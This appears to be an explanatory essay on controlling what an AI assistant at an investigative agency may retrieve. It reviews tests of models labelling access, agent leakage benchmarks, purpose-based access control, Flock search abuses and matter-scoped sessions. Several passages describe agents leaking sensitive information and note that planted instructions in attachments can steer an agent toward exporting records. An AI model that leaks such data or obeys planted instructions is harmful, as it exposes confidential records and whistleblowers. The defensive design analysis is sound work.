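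They then replaced the human labeller with a model and changed nothing else. The model saw each document's title, type, subject and full text, along with definitions of the sensitivity tiers and some guidance, such as restricting mental health records to doctors. They tested six models, one both with and without extended reasoning, which made seven configurations. Each configuration labelled all the documents five times with the same instructions.

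The table gives the results. All columns except the last come from the first of the five runs.

| Model | Tier correct | Role list correct | Wrongly released, of 2,261 | Wrongly refused, of 259 | Decisions that changed between runs, of 2,520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
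| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models did much better on sensitivity tiers than on role lists. A document's text is evidence of its tier, because the tier describes what the document contains. But a role list records somebody's decision, and the text of a lab report doesn't establish whether the billing office may see it. When Thornton and colleagues restored the handwritten fields one at a time, they traced every wrongful release to the role list.

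Most of the 2,520 requests were easy refusals, such as an IT contractor asking for a prescription, so the errors look small as a share of the total. Only 259 requests were legitimate, and GPT-5.4's labels blocked 39% of them. Even the best configuration on this measure, GPT-5.4-mini, blocked 10%.

The models' labels also varied from run to run. With labels from Claude Opus 4.8, the gate permitted between 34 and 57 of the requests it should have refused, depending on the run. An agency that labels its archive once would be left with whatever labels that run produced. The Claude models ran with their default randomness, which may explain some of the variation, but the OpenAI models also varied, even though they ran with as little randomness as their settings allowed.

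Taking a majority vote over the five runs barely helped. It left 33 wrongful releases for Opus 4.8 and 66 for Sonnet 5, more than Sonnet 5 produced in any single run. Voting cancels random errors, but these errors were skewed toward granting access. In its first run, Sonnet 5 added roles that the policy withheld about twice as often as it left out roles that the policy allowed.

A separate test used court rulings instead of handwritten labels. Thornton and colleagues gave the models 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA and asked whether the law permitted each one, prohibited it or did not apply. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the courts' rulings 87.8% of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Overall accuracy means little here, because a model that never prohibited anything but got every other case right would score 90.7%.

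The clinic experiment used only synthetic documents from one kind of organisation, and nobody tried to attack the system. One person's labels served as the correct answers, so some of the role lists marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements. This doesn't affect the variation found between runs, because measuring it doesn't require labels.

Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in the test, dates from June 2026, and stronger models released since then will probably do better on tiers. They seem less likely to improve much on role lists, because the missing information isn't in the documents. An agency could give the model its complete access policy, but a policy detailed enough to settle the role list for every type of document is close to a lookup table, which software can apply without a model.

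Matter numbers should be easier to assign than role lists. Someone has usually already filed the record under a matter in the case system, so the label can copy that number. Records that arrive outside any case file, such as an email that discusses two investigations, are harder to label.

### When a model applies the rule

Other designs have a model judge each request as it arrives. *ARBITER* describes each role in a paragraph of ordinary language and asks a model which roles could plausibly have sent a given question. If the user's role is among them, the question goes through, and the answer gets a similar check. An administrator can change a role by editing its paragraph.

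Its designers tested it with 389 questions about spells in the game Dungeons & Dragons, where each type of character may read only about its own spells. The best model was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a static filter that checked the user's role against tags on each document. The reported precision and recall imply a larger difference in leaks, with the model-based filters letting through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and the static filter about 5.

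The static filter failed when the search missed the relevant document or when the answering model had already learned the spell in training. Comparing roles with tags did not cause these failures, either. A confidential case file is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The tested models, such as Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1-8B, are small and old, chosen so that a company could run them on its own computers. ARBITER's designers accept that its error rate may be too high for classified documents.

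In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow database permissions. Each model received a question, a user's role, and the tables and columns open to that role. It had to write a query if the role allowed one and refuse otherwise. They scored refusals with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused.

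With a single prompt, Mistral-7B scored 0.60 on the Spider databases. When one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the permissions, the score rose to 0.87. Training Mistral-7B on examples of permitted and forbidden requests raised the score to 0.93. But on BIRD, a set of databases it had not trained on, the trained model scored only 0.66, while the arrangement with a separate checker scored 0.82.

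Every arrangement performed worse with longer policies. On BIRD, a pair of GPT-4o-mini models, one writing and one checking, scored 0.90 with short policies and 0.69 with long ones. This is a bad sign for government, where access policies tend to be long. All the models in this study are small by current standards, and newer ones would surely score higher.

*LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) reports the best result for a model in this role. A version of Mistral 7B trained on access decisions reached 98.5% accuracy, while conventional role-based and attribute-based systems reached 14.5% and 58.5%. The rules came from a homework management system and depended on the state of the work. For example, a grader could grade an assignment only after at least two reviews. The correct answers for the test came from evaluating those rules mechanically, and Klisura and colleagues also used a fixed program to produce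 theirs. When a program can work out every correct answer, an agency might as well use it instead of a model.

Permissioned LLMs, a 2025 design by Jayaraman and colleagues, build access boundaries into the model's parameters. According to Klisura and colleagues, records that require the same credentials form a domain, and the designers train a small part of the model separately for each domain. This suits broad, stable divisions such as finance and healthcare better than the finer roles inside them. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) also concerns "embedding authorization into large language models," according to its subtitle.

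Training a model on records suits investigations poorly, because the hypothetical agency would have to train separately for every matter and retrain whenever a court sealed a record. An answer from the model's parameters would also have no source document to show a defence lawyer. With a search index, the agency can delete the sealed passages and show which passages the model received.

### Deciding what to pass on

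The hypothetical investigator is allowed to read both matters, so the danger is that the assistant will carry information from one to the other. Tests of workplace agents examine a similar situation, in which the agent can read everything its user can and has to decide what to include in a message to someone else.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 workplace scenarios. In each one, the agent could normally find four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not have. The share of scenarios in which the agent disclosed at least one forbidden item ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. However, DeepSeek-R1 passed on only 53% of the information the recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something forbidden in 27.8% of scenarios.

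Ordinary pressure from users made violations more common. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed relevant sources for the agent without first checking them for sensitive material. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and the share of needed information it passed on fell to 81%. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, possibly because the smaller ones missed sensitive details in long documents.

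Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate and included a sensitive background-check record. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had the lowest leakage rate at 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest at 94.4%. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, Opus 5 leaked at least once on 46% of them.

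These rates don't show how often the agents would leak in normal work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked and didn't give the agents the disclosure rules. The comparisons within the test are more informative. The same model, Opus 5, leaked on 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different agent software, OpenClaw. On average, the agents leaked 29.4% of the social security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. Models seem to miss information that is sensitive only in context more often than information that looks sensitive anywhere. Most details that identify a whistleblower, such as who attended a particular meeting, are sensitive only in context.

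### The case for model judgement

There are good arguments for giving models some part in these decisions. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) argues that no rule written in advance can cover every combination of circumstances. In one of its examples, a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review by mentioning deviations from a procedure and "remediation actions", even though it did not name the audit. A gate that checks the permitted roles on each document would have let the agenda through.

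Before a model acts, PrivacyFlow makes it list each piece of information it plans to share, where that information came from and what the recipient already knows. The model then works out what the recipient could infer, and removes details or asks the user if the risk is too high. Staab and colleagues tested this with six models on 986 sequences of office tasks. PrivacyFlow reduced the number of steps with a privacy failure by 53% to 80%. Telling a model to preserve privacy changed the share of steps without a failure by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

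This is a large improvement, but not enough to replace a gate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with no detected leak in 81.7% of sequences (up from 51.6%), though nearly one in five still contained a leak. The model can also ignore its own plan, because the list of approved information is only guidance. GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89% of steps, and people asked that often will probably start approving everything.

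A model like this could work behind a gate, able to withhold records that the gate has released but not to release records that the gate has blocked. Its mistakes would then hide some useful material from the investigator without exposing anything new.

A more practical argument concerns old archives, where a gate that refuses by default hides every record that nobody has labelled. Suppose the hypothetical agency's million passages come from 100,000 documents, and a clerk needs five minutes to label each one. Labelling them all would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, and many real archives are far larger. Investigators will miss evidence in the unlabelled records until the clerk finishes.

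Microsoft is planning a control in Purview, its data protection product, that would keep sensitive files and emails out of its Cowork assistant's answers even if they have no label. It would work only if the system has already classified them as sensitive, so an unlabelled file that the classifier misses would presumably remain available. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027.

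Supporters of model judgement also point out, correctly, that rigid rules block legitimate work. An investigator who can't get a needed record from the assistant will find a less controlled way to get it. But the models in the clinic experiment blocked plenty of legitimate work too.

Thornton and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model drafts the descriptive labels, an accountable official checks the fields that determine access, and the gate enforces the approved version. They have not tested it. The obvious risk is that the official stops reading the drafts, because someone who has approved a hundred correct ones in a row is likely to approve the next without checking it.

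It is unsafe to save effort by sending officials only the documents on which repeated runs disagree, because a model can make the same mistake in every run. In the clinic results, GPT-5.4 gave the same role list in all five runs for 76% of documents, but its list was right for only 23%, so for more than half of the documents it gave the same wrong list every time.

Officials would do better to make fewer, larger decisions. The clinic's 105 documents used only nine role lists. An official could write those nine lists carefully and specify which types of document each one covers, and the model could suggest each document's type. In an agency organised by matter, the equivalent decision is who belongs on each case's staff list, and a supervisor already makes that decision when the case opens.

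### Turning a policy into code

Models can also help write the rules. Officials usually state policies in ordinary language, but a gate needs them in a formal language such as Rego or Cedar. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested translating policies in stages, with checks along the way. This method covered more of the intended policy than a single prompt did and produced fewer serious errors, such as missing refusal rules and incomplete conditions. The results suggest that interpreting the original wording is harder for models than writing the code.

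A missing refusal rule is easy to overlook. Suppose the policy is "Procurement investigators may read records about firms under investigation, except records from whistleblower complaints." If the model leaves out the exception, its code will still work for ordinary invoices and contracts, and staff may not notice the omission until a complaint appears in an answer. The policy may also be unclear, because it doesn't specify whether the exception covers an invoice that a whistleblower attached to a complaint if the fraud team obtained the same invoice separately.

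Even so, it is safer to have a model draft a rule than apply one. The official can read the draft, settle the unclear points and test it on requests with known answers before anyone relies on it. Once approved, the code always gives the same answer to the same request. The tests should include many requests that the gate must refuse, because testing only permitted requests can't reveal a missing exception.

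### A correct label that software ignored

Rules and labels protect records only if the software applies them. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, summarised emails that users had marked confidential, even though their organisations had set up labels and data loss prevention policies to keep Copilot away from such messages. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft identified the problem on January 21. The bug affected messages in the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox.

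Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to Fox News, reported in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*. The company began rolling out a fix in early February and did not say how many organisations the fault had affected. A notice about the fault appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England, and TahawulTech reports that the notice listed the cause as a "code issue". The health service told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information.

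Microsoft said in its statement that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is probably right, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the labels were meant to restrict the assistant regardless of what its user could read, and a matter-scoped session depends on the same kind of restriction. If that restriction failed for the hypothetical investigator, the assistant would quote a complaint that the investigator is authorised to open, so no ordinary access alarm would go off.

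Microsoft has not explained the fault in detail. It affected only some folders, so the check may have depended on the route Copilot took to a message. Sending every request through one gate makes it harder to leave a route unchecked, though the gate's own code can have bugs.

An agency can test for this by putting a labelled dummy record in every folder and case file, having the assistant search for each one every day, and raising an alarm if any of the text reaches the context window. A single appearance proves that something is broken when a fixed rule decides access. If a model decided access, occasional appearances would be normal, and the agency would have to work out whether the failure rate had changed.

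## Purpose as a condition of access

Purpose-based access control grants access to a record only when the request's purpose is allowed for that record. The clinic's gate would let the hypothetical investigator read the whistleblower's complaint while working on the fraud matter, because the investigator has a suitable role and is assigned to both matters. With purpose-based control, the investigator could read the complaint to handle it, but not to work on the fraud matter.

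Role and attribute rules mostly rely on facts that an agency can look up, such as a person's job, a record's sensitivity or a computer's location. None of these facts changes when the investigator switches from one matter to the other, so the rules produce the same result for both. An attribute rule can treat purpose as another property to compare, and many systems would probably do so. But someone has to tell the software the purpose, usually the person who wants the record.

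### A purpose on every query

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed making databases responsible for protecting the privacy of the data they hold, as the Hippocratic oath does for doctors and their patients. The proposal drew on privacy laws such as the US Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people object, with some exemptions, when a federal agency obtains records for one purpose and uses them for another. A Hippocratic database stores the purposes for which it collected each piece of personal information, runs only queries that fit those purposes, and deletes the information once it has served them.

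The example is an online bookseller. One customer, Alice, lets the shop use her data only to complete her purchase, while another, Bob, also wants recommendations. Every query has a purpose attached, and the database makes three checks.

1. Before the query runs, the database checks that the user may act for that purpose and that the purpose covers every field in the query. A customer service employee who gives the purpose as "purchase" still can't read credit card numbers, because only the billing software may read them for that purpose.
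2. While the query runs, the database hides every record whose purposes don't include the query's. A query for "recommendations" finds Bob's books but not Alice's.
3. Before releasing the results, the database compares the query with the user's past queries for the same purpose. Customer service might normally look at fewer than 1,000 records a day, all of them open orders. An employee who suddenly asks for the email address of every registered customer would stand out.

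The third check exists because the first two can't stop that employee. Customer service needs email addresses every day, and the employee gave a legitimate purpose.

Agrawal and colleagues offered a rough design to start a discussion. They worried about speed, so they suggested giving each purpose one bit, which would let a computer check a record in a single operation if there were fewer than 32 purposes. An investigative agency has far more matters than that, but most records belong to only one, and comparing two matter numbers is just as quick.

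### A tree of purposes

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, gave an exact test for whether a purpose fits a record. They arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, with general purposes at the top and specific ones below. In their example, a company's marketing purposes branch into narrower ones, down to emails about special offers. An investigative agency could put its matters at the bottom of the tree:

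- All work
  - Investigations
    - Procurement fraud
      - Matter 26-0117
      - Matter 26-0209
    - Whistleblower complaints
      - Matter 26-0342
  - Staff discipline

Each record has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. A request states one purpose, and the database permits it if

AP ∈ AIP↓ and AP ∉ PIP↕

AP is the access purpose stated in the request. AIP↓ is the set of the record's allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. PIP↕ is the set of the record's prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A purpose in both sets is prohibited.

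Take a bank statement from matter 26-0117. Suppose its label allows procurement fraud work in general, but a judge has barred the agency from using it in 26-0209, another fraud case. The two sets are then

AIP↓ = {procurement fraud, 26-0117, 26-0209}

PIP↕ = {26-0209, procurement fraud, investigations, all work}

| Stated purpose | In AIP↓? | In PIP↕? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter 26-0117 | Yes | No | Permitted |
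| Matter 26-0209 | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Procurement fraud | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Matter 26-0342 | No | No | Refused |
| Staff discipline | No | No | Refused |

The database refuses "procurement fraud" even though the label explicitly allows it. A general purpose includes the specific ones below it, so anyone who obtained the statement for procurement fraud could then use it in the prohibited matter, 26-0209. To read the statement, the investigator has to name a permitted matter. This side effect is useful for an agency that wants every search tied to a case, because a single prohibition rules out the vague purposes above it. However, if an official prohibits "all work", nobody can read the record, whatever its allowed list contains.

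The label on the whistleblower's complaint would allow access only for matter 26-0342. A request to open it for the fraud matter would fail, even though the same investigator could open it a minute later by stating 26-0342 as the purpose.

In the model, a label on a folder also applies to everything inside it, so officials don't have to label every record. A record's own label can override a weak folder label but not a strong one. If the agency puts a strong label on all of 26-0342 prohibiting its use for fraud work, a clerk can't accidentally give the fraud team access to one of its emails. Labels don't pass through references, so the complaint doesn't take on the label of a memo in the fraud file that cites it.

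Byun and colleagues separately check whether a person's role allows them to state a given purpose, sometimes only under certain conditions. In their example, email marketing staff may use customer data to send service updates only if that is their particular task and the time is between 9 am and 5 pm. Permission to state a general purpose also covers the more specific purposes below it in the tree. An agency that let all its investigators state "investigations" would therefore let them name any matter, including ones they don't work on. It should instead grant permission for each matter separately, using the list of assigned staff.

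### Declared and actual purposes

These checks establish that the investigator is allowed to state a purpose and that the purpose fits the record, but they cannot establish that the purpose is true. If the investigator gives 26-0342 as the purpose while looking for evidence about price increases, the database releases the complaint, because the request is identical to an honest one.

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing proposed that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as fully as possible, and if doing nothing instead would have served the purpose less well. They model planning with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical way to represent choosing actions under uncertainty. The model lists the situations a person can be in, the actions available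 in each, the probability of every outcome, and a score for how well the outcomes serve the purpose. The best plan has the highest expected total score.

Under this definition, an action can be for a purpose even if it fails. An investigator who interviews a witness and learns nothing still conducted the interview for the case. Tschantz, Datta and Wing surveyed people about how they use the word "purpose", and their answers fitted the planning account.

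An auditor can check the log against this definition. Suppose the log shows that the investigator gave 26-0342 as the purpose, opened the complaint and then pasted two paragraphs from it into the fraud file. Any sensible plan for handling the complaint includes opening it. Pasting the paragraphs into the fraud file does not help resolve the complaint, so no best plan for that purpose includes that step. The auditor can conclude that the investigator either was not acting only for the stated purpose or made a mistake.

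If the investigator had read the complaint and stopped, the auditor could not have told which purpose the investigator had, because reading it fits both. The most an auditor can learn from behaviour is that it contradicts the stated purpose. An investigator who remembers the complaint and uses it in the fraud case a week later may leave no trace.

The method also needs a model of how an investigation should go, with probabilities and scores. Building one is plausible for a routine process such as paying a claim. It is close to hopeless for a fraud investigation, because nobody knows at the start which steps will help, and an honest investigator who follows a bad hunch would look much like a dishonest one. An AI assistant also makes the log harder to interpret, because the follow-up searches it chooses itself reflect its own goal, which may differ from the investigator's.

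### Markings and justifications

Commercial platforms combine barriers with questions to the user. Palantir (2024) describes both in a whitepaper about its own products, which governments and companies use to bring together data from many systems.

The barriers are markings that determine who can see data. Administrators can attach them as data enters the platform, down to a single cell in a table, and can tie them to a project, a workflow or a whole organisation. The restrictions also apply to derived data, such as a new table that an analyst creates by transforming a marked one.

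This matters for an assistant because summaries are also derived data. If the complaint is marked for matter 26-0342, a summary of it should carry the same marking, so that someone without access to the complaint can't get round the restriction by reading the summary. To do this, the software has to track which records went into each summary. An answer assembled from ten passages would need the markings of all ten, and inheriting markings this cautiously can leave useful documents that hardly anyone may open.

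The questions come from a feature called Checkpoints. Administrators choose which actions need a justification, such as exporting data or opening certain fields, and what form it takes, such as a ticked box or free text. When a user tries one of these actions, the platform prompts the user for the justification and records it with their identity and the time.

A marking can stop a person who would lie, whereas a free-text justification mostly creates evidence for later. Still, people may hesitate to put a false reason next to their name. The whitepaper is a vendor's account, written partly to sell the platform, and it describes what the features are for without testing how well they work.

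### A certificate for each request

Even when a user is honest about their purpose, an AI agent may do something the user never asked for. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, address this by turning each request into a short-lived certificate, which is a record on the server of what the request justifies. The agent can use only the tools and data that the certificate covers.

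Suppose a user asks the agent to show this period's records and summarise any anomalies. The agent's credentials might also allow it to export and delete records, because other tasks require those permissions.

1. A gateway outside the agent reads the user's message and writes a certificate. This one allows reading and summarising, covers only the current period's records, and rules out exports and changes.
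2. The gateway removes the export and delete tools from the list that the agent sees.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the gateway compares both the tool and the details with the certificate. If the agent calls the export tool by name anyway, the call fails.
4. The ordinary access rules still apply. A certificate can only narrow them, so a misread request can't give anyone access that the rules deny.

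The gateway checks the details of each action as well as the tool used. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one for 2350, the gateway refuses or asks the user what they meant. If the user asks the agent to find duplicates and delete the one they approve, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion only after the user has picked a record.

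The gateway writes certificates only from what the user typed. An attachment may contain an instruction to export every record, and the agent may obey it, but the instruction can't add exports to the certificate.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 176 synthetic tasks. When they supplied correct certificates, their combined measure of excess access fell from 1 to 0. In 306 end-to-end trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe actions. It accepted unsafe proposals at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it never carried out. A stricter version eliminated these drafts but also blocked much legitimate work.

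The main remaining weakness is in writing the certificate. If the gateway interprets "show me this period's records" too broadly, the agent can exceed the request while staying within the user's ordinary rights. Adding the matter number to the certificate would help, because software can copy the number instead of interpreting a sentence.

Certificates limit an agent to what the user's request says, but a dishonest user can word the request to hide its real purpose. Zhu and Wang define intent as the content of the request, not the user's state of mind. An investigator who asks for the complaint under 26-0342 for a false purpose therefore still gets an accurate certificate.

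### Reasons that anyone can type

Flock Safety's licence plate searches show what happens when thousands of people have to state a purpose. Flock's cameras record about 20 billion plate scans a month across the United States. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that officers can search these scans without a warrant, although police departments agree by contract to run searches only for genuine investigations.

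At first, Flock asked officers to give a reason for their searches and by default accepted any text. In a letter to the company, Senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote that in data on 11.4 million searches over six months, more than 14% of the reasons were just the word "investigation", with no case number. That is about 1.6 million searches.

Local records look similar. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group told the Post that less than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case. RANGE Media found ambiguous entries in Spokane County, Washington, such as "TBD", which might stand for theft by deception or mean that the officer hadn't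 decided on a reason.

Vague reasons also make auditing time-consuming. Norfolk runs about 315 searches a day. Spending one minute on each would take a supervisor more than five hours a day, and a minute isn't long enough to check whether a reason like "inv" was true.

Officers accused of misusing the system gave the same kinds of ordinary reasons as other users. Prosecutors allege that a Milwaukee officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner, and typed "investigation" each time. According to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, the case came to light because one of the two people he searched for looked up a plate on a website that publishes search logs. In another Wisconsin case, an officer labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty.

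In June 2025 Flock also tried to use the reasons as a filter, introducing a tool to block impermissible searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that prohibit sharing data for them. According to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". Such a filter cannot catch people who give a false or vague reason for a forbidden search.

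In December 2025, Flock made officers choose an offence from a menu before every search. Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*, explains that free text became optional unless the officer chose "Other" or the agency required it. The menu makes records tidier and searches easier to count by offence. But an officer looking for an ex-partner can still pick "stolen vehicle", and the ACLU objected that the menu simply gives police a list of acceptable answers.

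Agencies had been able to require a case number since July 2025. When an agency turned on an earlier version of that setting, it also stopped requiring its officers to give any reason for searching other agencies' data. Wyden reports that Flock removed this option on August 18, 2025, shortly after his staff asked about it.

### From an optional number to a required one

In August 2026, the Post reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of licence plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said that officers had spied on partners, former partners, former partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. A police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The Institute for Justice has since listed 197 incidents, though its list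 also includes wrongful stops and other problems unrelated to false reasons.

About a week after the Post's investigation, Flock's chief executive announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for an administrator to review. Every police customer will also have to use Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for abnormal activity. More than a third of customers had already adopted it voluntarily.

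Audit Assistance resembles the third check in a Hippocratic database. It looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Techlicious adds that it can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Flock keeps the full criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them, but the secrecy also makes the tool hard for outsiders to assess.

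Langley also announced an automatic lockout, which would suspend users with abnormal activity until an administrator reviewed it. The Post reported the same day that Flock was still considering the lockout. In late September the company was still building it, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026).

The ACLU dismissed the case code requirement as a failed voluntary measure that Flock was now making mandatory. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Langley, in an interview about the changes, said civil liberties advocates had long been calling for such a requirement. Langley has a point, because Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, had told the Post shortly before that every search should require a case number. Stanley argued that a number makes lies harder to tell and easier to detect in a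 department that is managed well enough to care. A case code is better than a typed reason only if someone looks it up.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the arrests. Langley told the Post that the audit logs had exposed officers who abused their power, and that he wanted to find all of them. The police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the Audit Assistance tool flagged their searches. The ACLU objects that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU is right, because a rise in arrests after a new audit shows that the audit finds some misuse, but not how much it misses. Flock has told the Senate that it keeps no consolidated count of confirmed misuse, so nobody can determine the share caught from Flock's own records.

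An agency's administrators may also be the wrong people to review its searches. In some towns, the police chief is the Flock administrator, and several of the officers accused of misuse were chiefs. If lifting a lockout requires only the administrator's approval, a chief who is the administrator could lift their own.

Some critics think that any number an officer supplies isn't enough. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that judges should use warrants to decide who can search. Unlike a case number, a warrant requires approval from someone who doesn't want the data. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, told the Post that most plate searches are urgent and that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to a threat. That argument is much weaker for an assistant that searches case files, because an hour's delay in those searches rarely endangers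 anyone.

States have begun to write their own requirements. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that Missouri now requires officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and agencies to audit searches every month. Monthly audits are better than none, but if officers only have to state a purpose, the system is again relying on a free-text box.

### Checking the number

The word "required" can describe very different controls. The software may block a search only until the officer types something in the case field. Or it may look up the number in the agency's case system and block the search if the case doesn't exist, has closed or belongs to somebody else. Rankin and Lauer report that Flock's codes will have to come from the agency's records management system. Langley's announcement doesn't mention automatically checking the codes against that system. The Record's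 *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that it was unclear how Flock would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

The table shows what each further check would add.

| Check | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The text looks like a case number | "hehehe", "investigation" | An invented number |
| The case exists | Invented numbers | Any real number, including old ones |
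| The case is open | Numbers from closed cases | A colleague's open case |
| The user works on the case | Other people's cases | Misuse of the user's own cases |
| The record or search is relevant to the case | Searches with no connection to the case | A relevant search for a private reason |

Checking only that a case exists is weak because agencies often number cases in order. Anyone in the hypothetical agency who has seen 26-0342 can guess that 26-0341 exists too. Checking that the case is also open rules out the numbers of closed cases, but the agency then needs a way to reopen a matter for an appeal or a records request. Otherwise, staff will enter the number of another open matter.

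The assignment check is the most valuable of these because it limits who can use a case number, which anyone can copy, to the few people assigned to the case. In one recent case of misuse, San Jose police officials say an officer searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. There may well have been a real, open case to which the woman's car was relevant. If so, and if the officer wasn't working on that case, only an assignment check would have stopped the search.

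The sheriff's office in Colleton County, South Carolina, makes such a check by hand. It revoked deputies' individual access to Flock, and the sheriff or chief deputy now grants access for specific cases, Police1 reports. The office audits each deputy's use after the case closes. This would be slow in a large agency, but software can make the same check by reading the staff list in the case system. The list has to be accurate, and supervisors have to add colleagues who step in to help. Who can edit the list also matters, because a chief who can open a case and assign himself to it passes every check up to relevance.

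It is hard to check whether a licence plate search is relevant to a case. Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, so the scans don't belong to any case when an officer searches them. The software could refuse any plate that isn't in the case file, but officers often search because they have just found a new car, so this would block much of the legitimate work.

Purpose is easier to check for case files, because the assistant can compare the matter number on a record's label with the one the investigator stated. The assistant loses this advantage when it also searches shared databases of travel, bank or vehicle records, where a valid matter number shows that the investigator has a case, but not that the case justifies looking up a particular person.

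Checking the number also makes the assistant depend on the case system. If that system is down, the gate should fail closed, so the investigator can't search until it comes back. Flock's emergency exception is reasonable for a missing child. For case files, the agency could require a second person to approve an override before the search runs, since reviewing a flag afterward can't undo a disclosure. Overrides also need to be rare, or supervisors will stop reading them.

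Even together, these checks don't stop the hypothetical investigator from stating the wrong matter. Matter 26-0342 exists and is open, the investigator works on it, and the complaint belongs to it, so the assistant will release the complaint and record that number, whatever the investigator means to do with the text. The record still helps, because if passages from the complaint later appear in the fraud file, the agency can see that the investigator obtained them under a different matter.

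## Sessions opened against one matter

A matter-scoped session is a conversation that a user opens against one matter, in which the assistant can retrieve only what the user is permitted to see for that matter. The hypothetical investigator enters 26-0117 at the start of the session, and the software attaches that number to every later search, including those the model starts on its own. If the investigator instead stated a purpose with each query, they could ask about the complaint and then the fraud case in the same conversation, and text from both would be in one context window. With matter-scoped sessions, the investigator has to open a second session to work on the complaint, and that session starts with nothing from the first.

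### From sign-in to disposal

A session could run as follows.

1. The investigator signs in, and the agency's identity system confirms who they are.
2. The investigator picks 26-0117 from a list of their own matters, which the software reads from the case system.
3. The gate checks in the case system that the matter exists, that it is open and that the investigator is on its staff list.
4. The gate issues a credential, a digitally signed record that names the user, the matter, the purpose and an expiry time, perhaps 30 minutes away. Any change to the matter number would invalidate the signature. The credential stays with the software around the model, because a planted instruction could get the model to pass on anything in its context window.
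5. Every search and tool call goes through the gate with the credential attached. The gate works out what the session may reach and limits the search to that.
6. If the investigator is still working when the credential expires, the gate repeats the checks in step 3 and issues a new one.
7. The session ends when the investigator closes it or leaves it idle, when a supervisor takes them off the matter, or when the matter closes. The gate cancels the credential and stops any work still in the queue.
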